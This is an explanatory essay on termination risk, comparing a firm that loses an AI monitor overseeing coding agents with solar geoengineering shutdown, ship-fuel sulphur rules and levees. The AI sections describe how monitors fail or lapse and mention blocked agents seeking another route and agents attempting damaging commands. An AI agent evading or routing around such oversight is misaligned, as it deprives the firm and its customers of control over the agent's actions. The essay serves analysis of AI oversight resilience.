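# Termination risk when AI safeguards or dependencies are suddenly withdrawn

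## What does it mean for a withdrawn safeguard to leave things worse than never having it?

Termination risk is the danger that losing a safeguard, or a service people have come to need, leaves them worse off than if they had never had it. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or size of a harm while it operates, such as a monitor, a filter, a rule or a pause. Termination shock, a term from research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, is the rapid return of a harm when whatever was suppressing it stops. The concern now applies to AI because firms use AI systems both to do work and to check it.

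Suppose a software firm lets AI agents change code, move files and restart servers on its live systems. At first, twelve employees read each action before it goes ahead. Then the firm rents an AI monitor to do this instead. The monitor catches more than the employees did, so the firm dismisses the employees. Two years later, the company behind the monitor switches it off. The agents are still running, and nobody at the firm has the job of checking them.

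The firm has obviously lost something, but it is harder to tell whether it would have done better never to rent the monitor. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a milder case. Reviewers keep their jobs but rely on an automated analysis service, and keeping every reviewer in practice begins to seem less urgent. Then the service becomes unavailable. The firm's policy says that experienced staff will take over, and Gan and Gan ask what establishes that those staff can still spot the errors.

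### Agents, monitors and providers

An AI model is the trained program that turns an input into text, code or some other output. An AI agent is a model plus the software that lets it do things. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users typically state a goal in ordinary language, and the agent makes its own plans and pursues the goal with tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, with much less human oversight than earlier systems had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their direct effect on the systems they connect to. For example, an agent can run a bad command that a chatbot could only write out.

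An AI monitor is an AI system that watches another AI system's actions and can flag or block them. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has one built in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another route. This appeals to businesses because, as Vorwerck (2026) points out in *Running auto mode in production*, a human who has to approve every command becomes the bottleneck once an agent's sessions run for hours or many run side by side. Casper and colleagues report that AI developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI in-house, including in safety evaluations.

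A model provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it, usually over the internet. Most customers have no copy of the model, so the provider can change it or switch it off remotely. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that an AI system can be accurate, fair and well documented and still be a serious liability if an important service depends on one outside provider and the firm using it has never rehearsed operating without that provider.

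What happens when a monitor disappears depends partly on its design. If the model behind Claude Code's check is overloaded and can't reach a decision, Claude Code does not automatically approve the action, according to Anthropic's documentation, though the agent can still read, search and edit inside its working folder. If the conversation has grown too long for the check to read, the software asks the user to decide, and a run with no user present stops. Anthropic can also temporarily turn off the whole mode from its own servers, and new sessions then start in manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. These responses return the decision to a person or halt the work. The firm in the example has no such person, so it can only stop its agents and lose their output, or let them run unchecked and accept the harm.

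### Three levels, and what a fall between them proves

Suppose the firm lets its agents run unchecked, and we measure harm by the number of damaging actions that take effect each month.

- **With the safeguard:** while the monitor runs, 2 damaging actions a month get through.
- **The never-had level:** if the firm had never rented the monitor, it would still have its reviewers, and 10 a month would get past them.
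- **After withdrawal:** the monitor is gone, and some new number get through.

Say the new number is 10. Harm has risen fivefold, but the firm is no worse off now than if it had never had the monitor, and it had two years of less harm in the meantime. The jump from 2 to 10 shows only that the monitor was useful, since removing any useful safeguard makes things worse than they were while it was in place.

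Now suppose damaging actions rise from 2 to 25 a month when the monitor is withdrawn, because nobody is reading the actions at all. Of the 23 additional actions, 8 (10 minus 2) are the ordinary loss of a benefit. The other 15 (25 minus 10) are harm the firm would not be suffering if it had never had the monitor. Termination risk concerns those 15, which can't be worked out from the total increase alone.

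The new number could also be 7, because the monitor may have exposed weak spots that the firm then fixed permanently. The level after withdrawal can therefore be above or below the never-had level, and there is no particular reason to expect the two to be equal. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that removing an AI system seldom restores the earlier conditions, since working routines, records and people's skills have changed around it. Whether such changes push harm above the never-had level, and by how much, depends on mechanisms such as lost skills and dismantled backups.

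### Worse at the moment, worse on balance

The firm is worse off at the moment because it has 25 damaging actions a month, when it would have 10 if it had never rented the monitor. This comparison covers only a single date, so it doesn't show that renting the monitor was a mistake.

Judging whether the firm is worse off on balance requires counting the whole period. The monitor prevented 8 damaging actions a month for 24 months, or 192 in all. If the firm then needs three months to hire and train new reviewers, after which harm returns to 10 a month, it suffers 15 more damaging actions than that in each of the three months, or 45 extra in all. That leaves a net 147 prevented. The firm was better off on balance throughout, even though each of those three months was worse than if it had never used the monitor.

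A withdrawn safeguard leaves things worse on balance when the extra harm after withdrawal outweighs all the benefit gained while it ran. In the example, the firm would have to stay unprotected for about 13 months for that to happen (192 divided by 15 is 12.8). The firm would also have done better without the monitor if it had lost it after only three months, because the monitor would have prevented 24 damaging actions, fewer than the 45 extra ones after its loss.

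Gan and Gan's illustration, which also uses made-up figures, shows much the same pattern, although it compares a good checker with a weaker one rather than with none. While the checkers work, the organisation with the best one catches 99.3 percent of errors and the organisation with the weakest catches 86.8 percent. When the checkers first fail, the first organisation catches 21.5 percent and the second catches 75.0 percent, because the first had stopped keeping its people in practice. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods as the first organisation retrains them. On Gan and Gan's assumptions, access to the better checker still lowers the minimum expected cost of errors and skill upkeep combined.

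Counting damaging actions equally is a big simplification. One deleted customer database could easily outweigh 147 botched file moves, so even a short gap in protection can leave things worse than never having the safeguard, if the worst events are bad enough and likely enough to happen during it. The sum should also include the firm's other gains, such as saved salaries and faster work. But the people who gain may not be the ones who lose. If the firm keeps two years of savings and its customers lose their data, judging the outcome "on balance" obscures the fact that the customers never agreed to bear losses for the firm's benefit.

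### Finding the never-had level

Nobody can observe the never-had level directly, because it is where the firm would be today if it had never had the monitor. The firm's record from before it had the monitor isn't a reliable substitute, because other conditions have changed since then.

Suppose that after two years the agents do twice as much work, so the old reviewers, had they stayed, would now miss 20 damaging actions a month instead of 10. If 18 a month get through after the monitor is withdrawn, the firm is slightly better off than if it had never had the monitor, even though the rise from 10 to 18 makes it look worse off. A before-and-after comparison can also hide harm. If the agents have instead become more careful, so that the reviewers would now miss only 4 a month, then 8 a month after withdrawal is twice what the firm would have had without the monitor, even though it looks like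 an improvement on the original 10.

The missing figure can be estimated from a control group of similar firms that run the same agents but never rented a monitor. Suppose those firms went from 12 damaging actions a month to 22 over the two years, a rise of 10. Adding that rise to the first firm's starting figure of 10 gives an estimate of about 20 a month if it had never had a monitor. This estimate holds only if the first firm, without a monitor, would have changed by the same amount as the others. It might not have, because firms that rent monitors may be those about to give their agents riskier jobs. With enough firms, assigning the monitor at random removes this problem, because the firms' plans no longer affect which of them get it.

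The control group also has to be one that never had the safeguard. An experiment might take an AI tool away from half its users and compare them with the half who keep it. The difference between those groups is the lost benefit, the gap between 25 and 2. However large it is, it doesn't show the size of the gap between 25 and 10.

Someone also has to decide what "never had it" means. Without the monitor, the firm might have kept its reviewers. It might equally have decided that agents were too risky to use at all, in which case it would have had no agent damage, but also nothing the agents produced. Two people can agree on every fact about the firm and still disagree about whether it ended up worse off, because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

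### What can be withdrawn

The monitor in the example is an oversight tool, as are filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests and the tests that developers run before release. Losing such a tool lets through a hazard that was there all along. The never-had level is the harm that would get through under whatever checks people would have kept if they had never had the tool.

Withdrawing an AI service that people rely on is different because it mostly takes away performance. A service becomes a dependency once people or systems need it to do their ordinary work. For a hospital that loses an AI that reads scans, the never-had level is how well its doctors would read scans today if they had always worked without it. A system can be both a safeguard and a dependency, as the firm's monitor was.

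The third kind is restraints on AI development: laws, moratoriums and promises by companies to hold back. Here the never-had level is the state of AI, and of the harm from it, that the world would have reached by the same date without the restraint. This is by far the hardest of these levels to estimate. When a restraint covers the whole world, there is no unrestrained world to compare it with, so any figure has to come from a model or from judgement.

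Withdrawal can be partial. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), which classifies the ways people lose AI companions, distinguishes losing the companion itself from losing a feature or having access limited. The chatbot platform Character.AI has made more than one of these changes. It removed certain copyrighted characters while the platform kept running, and it limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day before ending their open-ended chats. The same distinction applies to safeguards. If a monitor still blocks deletions but no longer checks outgoing data, only the second protection has been withdrawn.

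### Causes and warning

Frimpong lists the reasons organisations stop using AI systems: politics, a vendor's withdrawal, regulatory action, public backlash, a notable incident, or a reassessment of the costs. Outages and attacks belong on the list too. The consequences of each depend partly on whether anyone chose it and how much warning users get.

| Cause | Who chooses it | Warning to users |
|---|---|---|
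| Outage | Nobody | None |
| Attack | An outsider | None |
| Provider's insolvency | Usually nobody | Little |
| Commercial decision | The provider, or a customer cutting costs | As much as the decision-maker cares to give |
| Ban or change in the law | A legislature, regulator or court | Usually a date fixed ahead |
| Political order | A government | Anything from none to a long phase-out |
| Shutdown because the system is dangerous | The operator or an authority | Often none, since waiting prolongs the danger |

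Bank supervisors already make a similar distinction. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects a firm with an important outsourcing contract to have an exit strategy that treats a stressed exit, such as after the supplier fails or becomes insolvent, separately from a planned exit for commercial or strategic reasons. By contrast, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companies that discontinue an AI companion face few expectations or requirements to provide a continuity plan or help with the transition.

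Restraints tend to loosen with notice because legislation is slow and public. Under the European Union's AI Act, the strictest duties, those for high-risk systems, were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. Shelby recounts that a provisional political agreement of 7 May 2026 postponed the main ones to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties had not yet begun to apply, so this was a postponement rather than a withdrawal, but companies and the public could see it coming.

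Sometimes a safeguard is lost and nobody notices, which Shelby calls silent degradation. A model's input data shifts, or the provider changes the model, and its answers become less and less correct while still arriving on time and in the right format. Availability monitoring shows no problem. For the firm in the example, this could be worse than a shutdown, after which someone would at least know to call the reviewers back.

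Switching off a dangerous AI system is often the obvious remedy, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that it relies on being able to interrupt the system without creating an even greater hazard. If finance, medicine or logistics has come to depend on the system, an operator with full legal authority and physical access may still find it very hard to switch the system off.

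## What does termination shock mean in solar geoengineering, and how likely is it?

Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space. No country has deployed it, so what researchers know about stopping it comes from climate models, volcanic eruptions, and much debate about how governments behave. Most research concerns stratospheric aerosol injection, in which jets would release tiny reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere.

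### How the warming comes back

The particles would spread into a thin cloud around the globe, reflect some sunlight and cool the surface, but they would not reduce the greenhouse gases underneath. This is masking, which means suppressing a hazard's effects while its cause remains or grows. As long as people keep adding carbon dioxide to the air, the jets would have to maintain a thicker cloud each year to hold the temperature steady.

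If the jets stop, the particles fall out of the atmosphere within one to two years, while carbon dioxide stays there for centuries. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of what happens when such a programme fails, centres on this mismatch. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) reports that about 98 percent of the particles remain after a week and 92 percent after a month, and that the amount takes over eight months to fall by half. The temperature changes more slowly still, because the air and oceans take time to warm. After a sudden change in the planet's energy balance, roughly a quarter of the eventual warming arrives within a year, half within a decade and three quarters within a century.

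### How fast the planet would warm

How fast the planet warms after solar geoengineering stops depends heavily on how much warming the particles were offsetting. *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (McCusker et al., 2014) simulates a programme that begins in 2035 under RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. The programme first reverses about 1 °C of warming, then holds the temperature steady, and stops abruptly in 2060. Over the next 20 years the planet warms by 1.16 °C per decade, about six times the observed rate since 1975. Within 30 years of the stop it has warmed by nearly 4 °C, compared with less than 2 °C over the same period in the simulation without a programme.

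McCusker and colleagues then used a simpler model to vary the emissions and the stopping date. In these runs, the programme cancels all the additional heating from greenhouse gases after 2000. The ranges below reflect different assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

| Emissions | Programme stops after | Warming over the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (RCP8.5) | 20 years | 0.2–0.6 °C per decade |
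| Very high (RCP8.5) | 80 years | 0.6–2 °C per decade |
| Low (RCP2.6) | 20 to 80 years | Below about 0.4 °C per decade |

The warming rates in the first and last rows are similar to what those emissions would produce with no programme. Rates of 1 °C per decade or more occur when the world keeps emitting heavily for decades and relies on particles to mask the warming. Parker and Irvine point out that most model studies have assumed roughly this scenario, along with an instant and permanent stop to the programme.

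### Back to the never-had level, but too fast

In McCusker and colleagues' simulation, the temperature climbs after the programme stops towards the path it would have followed without one. Until it reaches that path, the world is still cooler than if nobody had ever sprayed anything, so judged by temperature alone, ending the programme is an ordinary loss of a benefit. The equivalent for the software firm that lost its AI monitor would be damaging actions rising from 2 a month back to 10 and stopping there.

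The extra damage therefore has to come mainly from the speed of the warming and from people and ecosystems not having adapted in the meantime. A farming region that warms by 2 °C over 60 years can change its crops, reservoirs and buildings as it goes. If particles keep the region cool for those 60 years, its farmers have little reason to adapt, and may then have only a decade or so to do it. Wild species can't plan ahead in either case. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) cites a study in which species trying to stay in a suitable habitat would have to migrate almost three times faster after an abrupt stop than under moderate warming. In McCusker and colleagues' simulation, about half the land that warms in the first five years also becomes drier, though they warn that models predict regional rainfall poorly.

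All this assumes that emissions would be the same with or without the programme. If governments respond to the cooling by delaying emissions cuts, more carbon dioxide accumulates, and after the programme stops the temperature can rebound past the level it would have reached without it. *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, 2026) includes two scenarios without geoengineering that indicate the possible size of this effect. The world ends the century 0.39 °C above a chosen target path if serious emissions cuts start in 2030, and 2.13 °C above it if they never start. If geoengineering led governments never to make the cuts they would otherwise have started in 2030, stopping it near the end of the century would eventually leave the planet about 1.7 °C hotter than if it had never begun.

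### Putting a price on speed

A damage estimate that looks only at temperature can hardly ever show a stopped programme doing worse than no programme, because the stopped programme never makes the world hotter. Estrada and colleagues therefore add a term for the rate of warming. Their formula for damage in a given year, as a share of world output, is

damage = α₁T² + ω · α₂T⁴

where T is the warming so far and ω is the probability of a climate catastrophe, such as the collapse of a major ocean current. The α's are constants, with the second set so that a catastrophe at 3 °C costs a quarter of world output. The probability depends on speed:

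ω = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(δ − 8)))

Here δ is the rate of warming divided by a "safe" rate of 0.015 °C a year. At eight times the safe rate, or 1.2 °C per decade, the probability is one half. The 1.16 °C per decade in McCusker and colleagues' simulation would give about 37 percent. In the model, δ never falls once it has risen, since some changes to the climate may be permanent.

In one of Estrada and colleagues' examples, a programme starts in 2020 and fails in 2030, and the masked warming returns over eight years. Total damages, discounted to the present, are 15 percent higher than if the programme had never existed, even counting the benefits of the ten years it ran. Had it kept running, they would have been 55 percent lower. If the programme instead fails in 2050, damages reach about $3,700 trillion, compared with $870 trillion with no programme, even though the warming returns more slowly,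 over 15 years. The economist Gernot Wagner told Luhn, in New Scientist's *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher*, that the study shows geoengineering "is riskier than it looks at first glance".

The exact figures are unreliable. Above about 4.2 °C of warming, the formula puts the cost of a catastrophe above total world output, which is impossible. Estrada and colleagues call their numbers illustrative, and their finding that early failure is worse than never starting depends on the speed term. But some allowance for speed is surely right, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that the speed of warming has no economic cost.

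### Why Parker and Irvine think a shock is unlikely

Estrada and colleagues assume that a stopped programme never restarts, as does *The Geoengineering Put*. Parker and Irvine asked how that could happen, and argue that a termination shock needs a large amount of cooling, a sudden stop, and an interruption lasting many months or longer.

They suggest that additional warming of a few tenths of a degree per decade would count as a shock. About half the eventual warming arrives within a decade, so a programme providing up to about 0.4 °C of cooling could stop overnight without exceeding a limit of 0.2 °C per decade. A larger programme could still end safely if the operators wound it down slowly, which at 0.2 °C per decade would take 50 years for each degree of cooling.

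The buffer period, the time between withdrawal and serious harm, matters most for an accidental stop. Parker and Irvine put it at several months for particles in the stratosphere, and later modelling broadly supports them. *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2024) simulated one-year and two-year interruptions, a permanent stop and a ten-year phase-out. According to SRM360, a one-year interruption to a large programme loses about 20 percent of the cooling, which soon recovers once spraying resumes. Reflective's *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption* uses Farley and colleagues' model and estimates that a programme providing 0.5 °C of cooling would lose about 0.2 °C in the two years after it stopped. A gap of a few months therefore looks harmless, but a two-year gap starts to be a problem.

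Parker and Irvine then considered how particular events might keep a programme shut down for longer than that. Terrorists would have to get past its defences and disable a large part of a fleet of hundreds of aircraft, probably spread over many airfields. A cyberattack might conceivably stop everything at once. Either attack would cause a shock only if nobody could repair the system or deploy spare equipment within the buffer period.

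An economic collapse would have to be enormous to make solar geoengineering unaffordable. Parker and Irvine assume that a very large programme costs $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. World output would have to fall by more than 90 percent before the setup cost exceeded 1 percent of the twenty largest economies' remaining output. For comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21 percent.

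A deliberate stop would also face obstacles. Opponents of geoengineering would have to win power and then choose a sudden end over a gradual one, and Parker and Irvine think few would. They compare such opponents to people who fought the construction of a nuclear power station near their homes, who would still want it decommissioned carefully to avoid a meltdown. The opponents would also have to stop every other country that has its own jets, because any of them could take over the spraying. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that, as a drawback, a poor country suffering droughts because of the programme might also be unable to stop it.

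Having several capable countries helps a great deal if their failures are independent. Suppose three countries keep aircraft in reserve, and each has a one-in-ten chance of failing to use them in time. The chance that all three fail is then one in a thousand. But if a single war would ground all three fleets, the chance of losing them all is at least the chance of that war, however many fleets there are.

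Parker and Irvine did not estimate the probability of any of these events or run new simulations. They conclude that termination shock is less likely than people had assumed because many things would have to go wrong at once. Their conclusion also depends on governments taking precautions that Parker and Irvine consider fairly simple.

### The objection from politics

In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, McKinnon, a political theorist at the University of Exeter, replies that the precautions are simple only if governments cooperate. Countries and private companies would have to trust one another for decades, possibly centuries. Spreading the programme around the world might not protect it. If China made the drones, Russia the nozzles, Iran the sulphur compounds and Canada the monitoring systems, an earthquake in China could stop the whole programme.

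Complete backup systems under separate control would avoid that problem, but McKinnon thinks they could make termination more likely. Whoever runs the programme has some control over the global temperature, so countries might race to build their own systems. A country with a working backup would have a reason to sabotage the existing programme and take its place.

This is a good objection to the claim that more backups always mean more safety. It doesn't quite show that sabotage would lead to a shock, because a saboteur who wants control of the climate has a strong reason to restart the spraying quickly. McKinnon grants that the replacement might arrive in time, but rivals would then have the same reason to attack the replacement. The danger would be a long fight in which nobody could keep enough aircraft flying.

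McKinnon also doubts that governments would pay for a restart just because they could afford it, since they could easily have afforded to cut emissions and largely haven't. But a government that restarts the spraying avoids severe warming within years, whereas much of the benefit of cutting emissions comes decades later and goes to other countries. Still, Parker and Irvine themselves cite the flood defences of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant as places where people failed to take precautions against a known danger, and they say that a robust system might never get built.

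Climate scientists raised similar doubts when Parker and Irvine's paper came out. In Carbon Brief's *Solar geoengineering* (McSweeney, 2018), Alan Robock of Rutgers University asked whether we can count on future politicians to be reasonable. Anthony Jones of the University of Exeter noted that Parker and Irvine's paper leaves out the case where one country or a small group goes ahead without the others' consent, which would raise the risk of geoengineering ending early. Ordinary climate scenarios do little to settle this. Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026) argue that these scenarios can't capture termination shock properly because they follow smooth paths and leave out policy reversals and economic shocks.

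McKinnon argues that planners should start from the worst case, even if they can't quantify it, when a well-understood mechanism could cause a massive loss that falls on other people. McKinnon doesn't claim to know that governments will behave badly. Starting from the worst case seems a reasonable rule for designing a programme, but it doesn't by itself settle whether to have one, because very rapid warming without geoengineering has bad worst cases too.

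### When another disaster ends the programme

Parker and Irvine accept that their precautions would fail in a global catastrophe. They discuss Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra's 2013 argument about a "double catastrophe", in which a nuclear war or pandemic ends the programme and survivors then face rapid warming as well as the effects of the first disaster. In the worst case, the warming could cause human extinction after a disaster that humanity would otherwise have survived.

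Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, treat this as an example of latent risk, which is dormant under one set of conditions and active under another. After a nuclear war, soot would first cool the planet, and then the loss of the geoengineering particles would heat it. They also consider a severe solar storm, which could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics worldwide for months. That would be a correlated failure, in which the main system and its backups fail together from a shared cause, and it could easily outlast the buffer period.

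They argue that geoengineering makes the likely outcomes of climate change milder and the unlikely ones much worse. They doubt that even governments that could afford to restart the spraying would do so promptly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, three billion more vaccine doses would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low.

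Tang and Kemp cite estimates of how likely such a disaster is. Those for a very large solar storm range from 0.46 to 20.3 percent over a decade or so, and one model puts accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9 percent a year. These figures are very uncertain, but small annual risks add up over a long programme. At 0.9 percent a year, the chance of at least one such war in 50 years is about 36 percent.

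In a model by Estrada and colleagues, geoengineering without any emission cuts leaves the world better off only if the chance of permanent failure stays below about 0.5 percent a year, or if the masked warming would return slowly. The nuclear war estimate alone would exceed that rough threshold if every such war permanently ended the programme. With strong emission cuts from 2030, geoengineering would mask much less warming, and it leaves the world better off in most of the cases they tried, except when the warming returns within five years.

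Parker and Irvine reply to the double-catastrophe argument that people already depend on farming and healthcare, whose collapse after a global disaster would also kill many of the survivors. This is true but not very reassuring, because adding another such dependency still makes things worse. Tang and Kemp concede, and Parker and Irvine agree, that the danger comes only from the very largest disasters combined with programmes that mask a lot of warming.

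The likelihood of termination shock therefore depends mostly on choices nobody has made yet. Brief interruptions seem quite probable over many decades and would do little harm. A full shock looks unlikely while several countries are able and willing to restart the programme. It becomes a serious possibility if countries use spraying to mask several degrees of warming for a century and assume that no war, storm or breakdown in cooperation will stop it for a couple of years.

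### An accidental test with ship fuel

Something like a small termination has already happened. Ships used to burn high-sulphur fuel, which produced particles that cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. In 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, cut the fuel's permitted sulphur content from 3.5 to 0.5 percent. *Abrupt reduction in shipping emission as an inadvertent geoengineering termination shock* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as an accidental termination shock with a substantial warming effect.

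The size of the effect is disputed. A wiki page by the think tank New Consensus, *maritime SAI and termination shock*, puts the additional heating at 0.2 to 0.27 watts per square metre. It also mentions estimates that the ship-fuel change may account for 80 percent of the heat the planet has taken up since 2020. A share that high would make sense only for the recent increase in heat uptake. McCusker and colleagues put the planet's total energy imbalance at 0.5 to 1 watt per square metre in the years before 2014, and even by that older measure the ship-fuel heating is between a fifth and about half of the total.

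If 0.2 to 0.27 watts is right as a global average, the planet would eventually warm by about 0.2 °C, with half of that in the first decade, given the climate sensitivity in McCusker and colleagues' main model. That rate is below the threshold of 0.2 °C per decade, so by Parker and Irvine's definition it is unmasking without a shock. The sudden jump in heating is about twenty times larger in McCusker and colleagues' 80-year scenario. The ship-fuel case also lacks the buffer that stratospheric particles provide, because particles near the surface last only days and nobody was trying to restore them. The rule's purpose was to remove sulphur from ships because it is air pollution.

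### Which parts of this apply to AI

An AI safeguard can mask a hazard in much the same way. A filter that blocks a model's answers about making weapons doesn't remove the model's knowledge, and a monitor that stops an agent's damaging commands doesn't make the agent less likely to issue them. If the software firm gives its agents more work each year because the monitor keeps stopping the damaging commands, the hidden hazard grows, as carbon dioxide does while the particles mask its warming. The argument about backups also applies, with the same weak point, since two monitors from different vendors are little better than one if both run on the same provider's model.

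The stock of carbon dioxide in the air has no close equivalent in the firm's case. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide and estimate how much warming the particles are masking. The firm has no comparable measurement of how its agents would behave without monitoring, and that behavior can change whenever the provider updates the model.

The buffer is also much less dependable. An AI monitor's protection doesn't continue for months after it stops. When the monitor goes offline, the agents' next command either waits or goes through unchecked, and serious damage could follow within minutes. People who lose a tool they use for their own work may have more of a buffer, since they may still remember how to manage without it, but researchers can't estimate the length of that buffer from records of volcanic eruptions.

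Restarting might be easy or impossible. A firm that keeps its systems compatible with a second provider could perhaps switch in an afternoon, far faster than any country could assemble a fleet of jets. A firm whose only provider has shut down, and whose former reviewers have found other jobs, could take months. McKinnon's point about willingness also applies here, because a firm that can afford a spare monitor may still decide not to pay for one.

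The most important difference is how far the harm can rise. Greenhouse gases limit the temperature rebound, so the temperature returns to about the level it would have reached without the programme, unless the programme itself encouraged more emissions. Because the firm dismissed its reviewers when it rented the monitor, its damaging actions could rise to 25 a month, above the 10 it would have had if it had never rented one.

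## What makes harm after withdrawal exceed the harm without any safeguard?

Harm after a safeguard is withdrawn exceeds the harm without any safeguard only if the safeguard caused a change that outlasts it. Otherwise, harm returns to the level it would have been at without the safeguard. At the software firm, the safeguard led to the dismissal of the reviewers, so after the withdrawal nobody was left to stop any of the 25 damaging actions that the agents attempt each month.

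A safeguard can cause such a change in at least five ways, and several can happen together. Floods and malaria are useful comparisons because the long history of levee failures and discontinued mosquito-control programmes provides a lot of data.

### Five ways to end up above the never-had level

The hazard can grow while the safeguard masks it. Damage gives people a reason to fix its cause, so when the safeguard prevents the damage, they leave the cause alone and it gets worse. If the firm's monitor quietly blocks every bad command, nobody replaces an agent that has become erratic, and after two years the agents might attempt 40 damaging actions a month. But if the agents would have reached 40 without the monitor, the harm without any safeguard would have risen too. Masking adds to the excess harm only to the extent that it stopped somebody from fixing the cause, as when governments delay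 cutting emissions because solar geoengineering is keeping the planet cool.

Other protections can decay while a safeguard is in place. Once the safeguard prevents most of the harm, older measures look redundant, and people stop funding them or checking that they still work. Those measures are then missing when the safeguard stops, as the reviewers were. Protections can also decay without anyone deciding to drop them, as when skills fade without practice or immunity to malaria fades without infection.

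People can also put more at stake because they feel safe. With the monitor running, the firm might give its agents access to the customer database, which it would never have done with only twelve busy employees watching. The number of damaging actions may stay the same, but each one can do more damage, and the firm may not be able to remove that access quickly.

Outside monitoring, payment or penalties can weaken people's own motives, an effect known as crowding out. Programmers who used to check their agents' work out of professional pride may come to see checking as the monitor's job. If they still see it that way after the monitor is withdrawn, they will check less than programmers who never had a monitor.

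Lastly, harm can return faster than people can adapt, as it would if a large solar geoengineering programme stopped suddenly. A firm that has just lost its monitor hasn't made the improvements to backups and procedures that it would have made gradually if it had faced damaging actions all along. It needs them all at once, and the excess harm lasts until it catches up.

The effects of these changes multiply. Suppose that, compared with never having had the safeguard, the agents attempt twice as many damaging actions, each does twice as much damage, and the share that gets through rises from 40 to 100 percent. Harm is then ten times as high, although no single change multiplies it by more than 2.5.

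### Building behind levees

A levee is a bank, usually of earth, that keeps a river off the low land beside it. Engineers design each levee for floods up to a certain size. A 50-year levee should hold back a flood that has a 1-in-50 chance in any year, but a bigger flood will flow over it. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood beyond that limit is about 45 percent.

The levee effect is the increase in building behind flood defences. The levee keeps out the small, frequent floods that used to remind people that the land was dangerous. After a few decades without a flood, the land seems as safe as any other building land, so people build on it. When a flood tops or breaks the levee, it reaches more property than it would have if the levee had never existed.

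There is decent evidence that this building happens. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new levees raised the rate of housing development by more than 50 percent compared with areas without levees. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use records. Building sped up more behind the levees than in the surrounding counties, although in some counties it slowed after a levee went up. The results also suggest that American floodplain regulation has gradually reversed the effect.

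Other results are less clear. Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, studied neighbourhoods that gained levees after the Flood Control Act of 1936, which led to the protection of about 5 percent of US land. House prices behind the levees rose relative to nearby areas, but the estimated effect on population density was positive or negative depending on the statistical method. Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation*, simulated a coastal community and found that the size of the levee effect depends heavily on factors that are hard to measure, such as how much households dislike risk.

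### Do levees leave people worse off than no levee?

More building behind a levee doesn't show that the levee did harm. Building 50 percent faster also raises the total number of homes by less than 50 percent, because some homes were already there. Suppose a town of 1,000 homes would add 20 a year without a levee and adds 30 a year with one. After 20 years it has 1,600 homes instead of 1,400, so a flood that reaches all of them does about 14 percent more damage.

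Losing a safeguard can do more harm than never having had it if other protections decay while it is in place. Suppose that without a levee, half the owners in a town would have sealed their homes against water, which prevents 85 percent of the damage to a home according to Haer, Husby and colleagues' *The safe development paradox* (2020). If nobody behind the levee seals their home and the levee fails, the same flood does about 1.7 times the damage it would have done had the levee never been built.

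Haer and colleagues simulate this interaction across the European Union. In their model, governments decide whether to raise dikes, and households decide whether to flood-proof their homes. In one version, households perceive much more danger after a flood, then less with each dry year until they underestimate the risk. In the simulations, extreme floods do considerably more damage where governments provide high protection, especially in large metropolitan areas. Average annual damage can still fall, because a once-a-century flood adds only a hundredth of its damage to that average. High protection can therefore leave a region worse off when a dike fails but better off on balance. Policies that encourage flood-proofing, such as financial incentives, largely cancel the added damage from extreme floods.

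A safeguard can also lead people to carry less insurance. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, find that American households' flood insurance coverage drops by 20 percent after a levee is finished. The drop comes before the government accredits the levee, the step that lowers insurance prices and relaxes the rule that many mortgage holders must be insured. Accreditation makes no further difference in their data. By contrast, Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, attributes residents' greater vulnerability to accreditation, because it cancels the insurance requirement. On either account, a family can be worse off after a breach than if the levee had never been built, even if the water does no more damage, because the family is less likely to have insurance to pay for it.

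*Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA* (Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues, 2016) models floods of several sizes in the Sny Island levee district in Illinois and Missouri, with and without its levees. The levees prevent at least $51.1 million of damage a year, mostly to farming. They also confine the river to a narrower space, which raises flood levels by 1.2 to 1.5 metres on average. If a levee fails, the water that pours in can stand higher than it would have if the river had spread across the plain with no levees in place.

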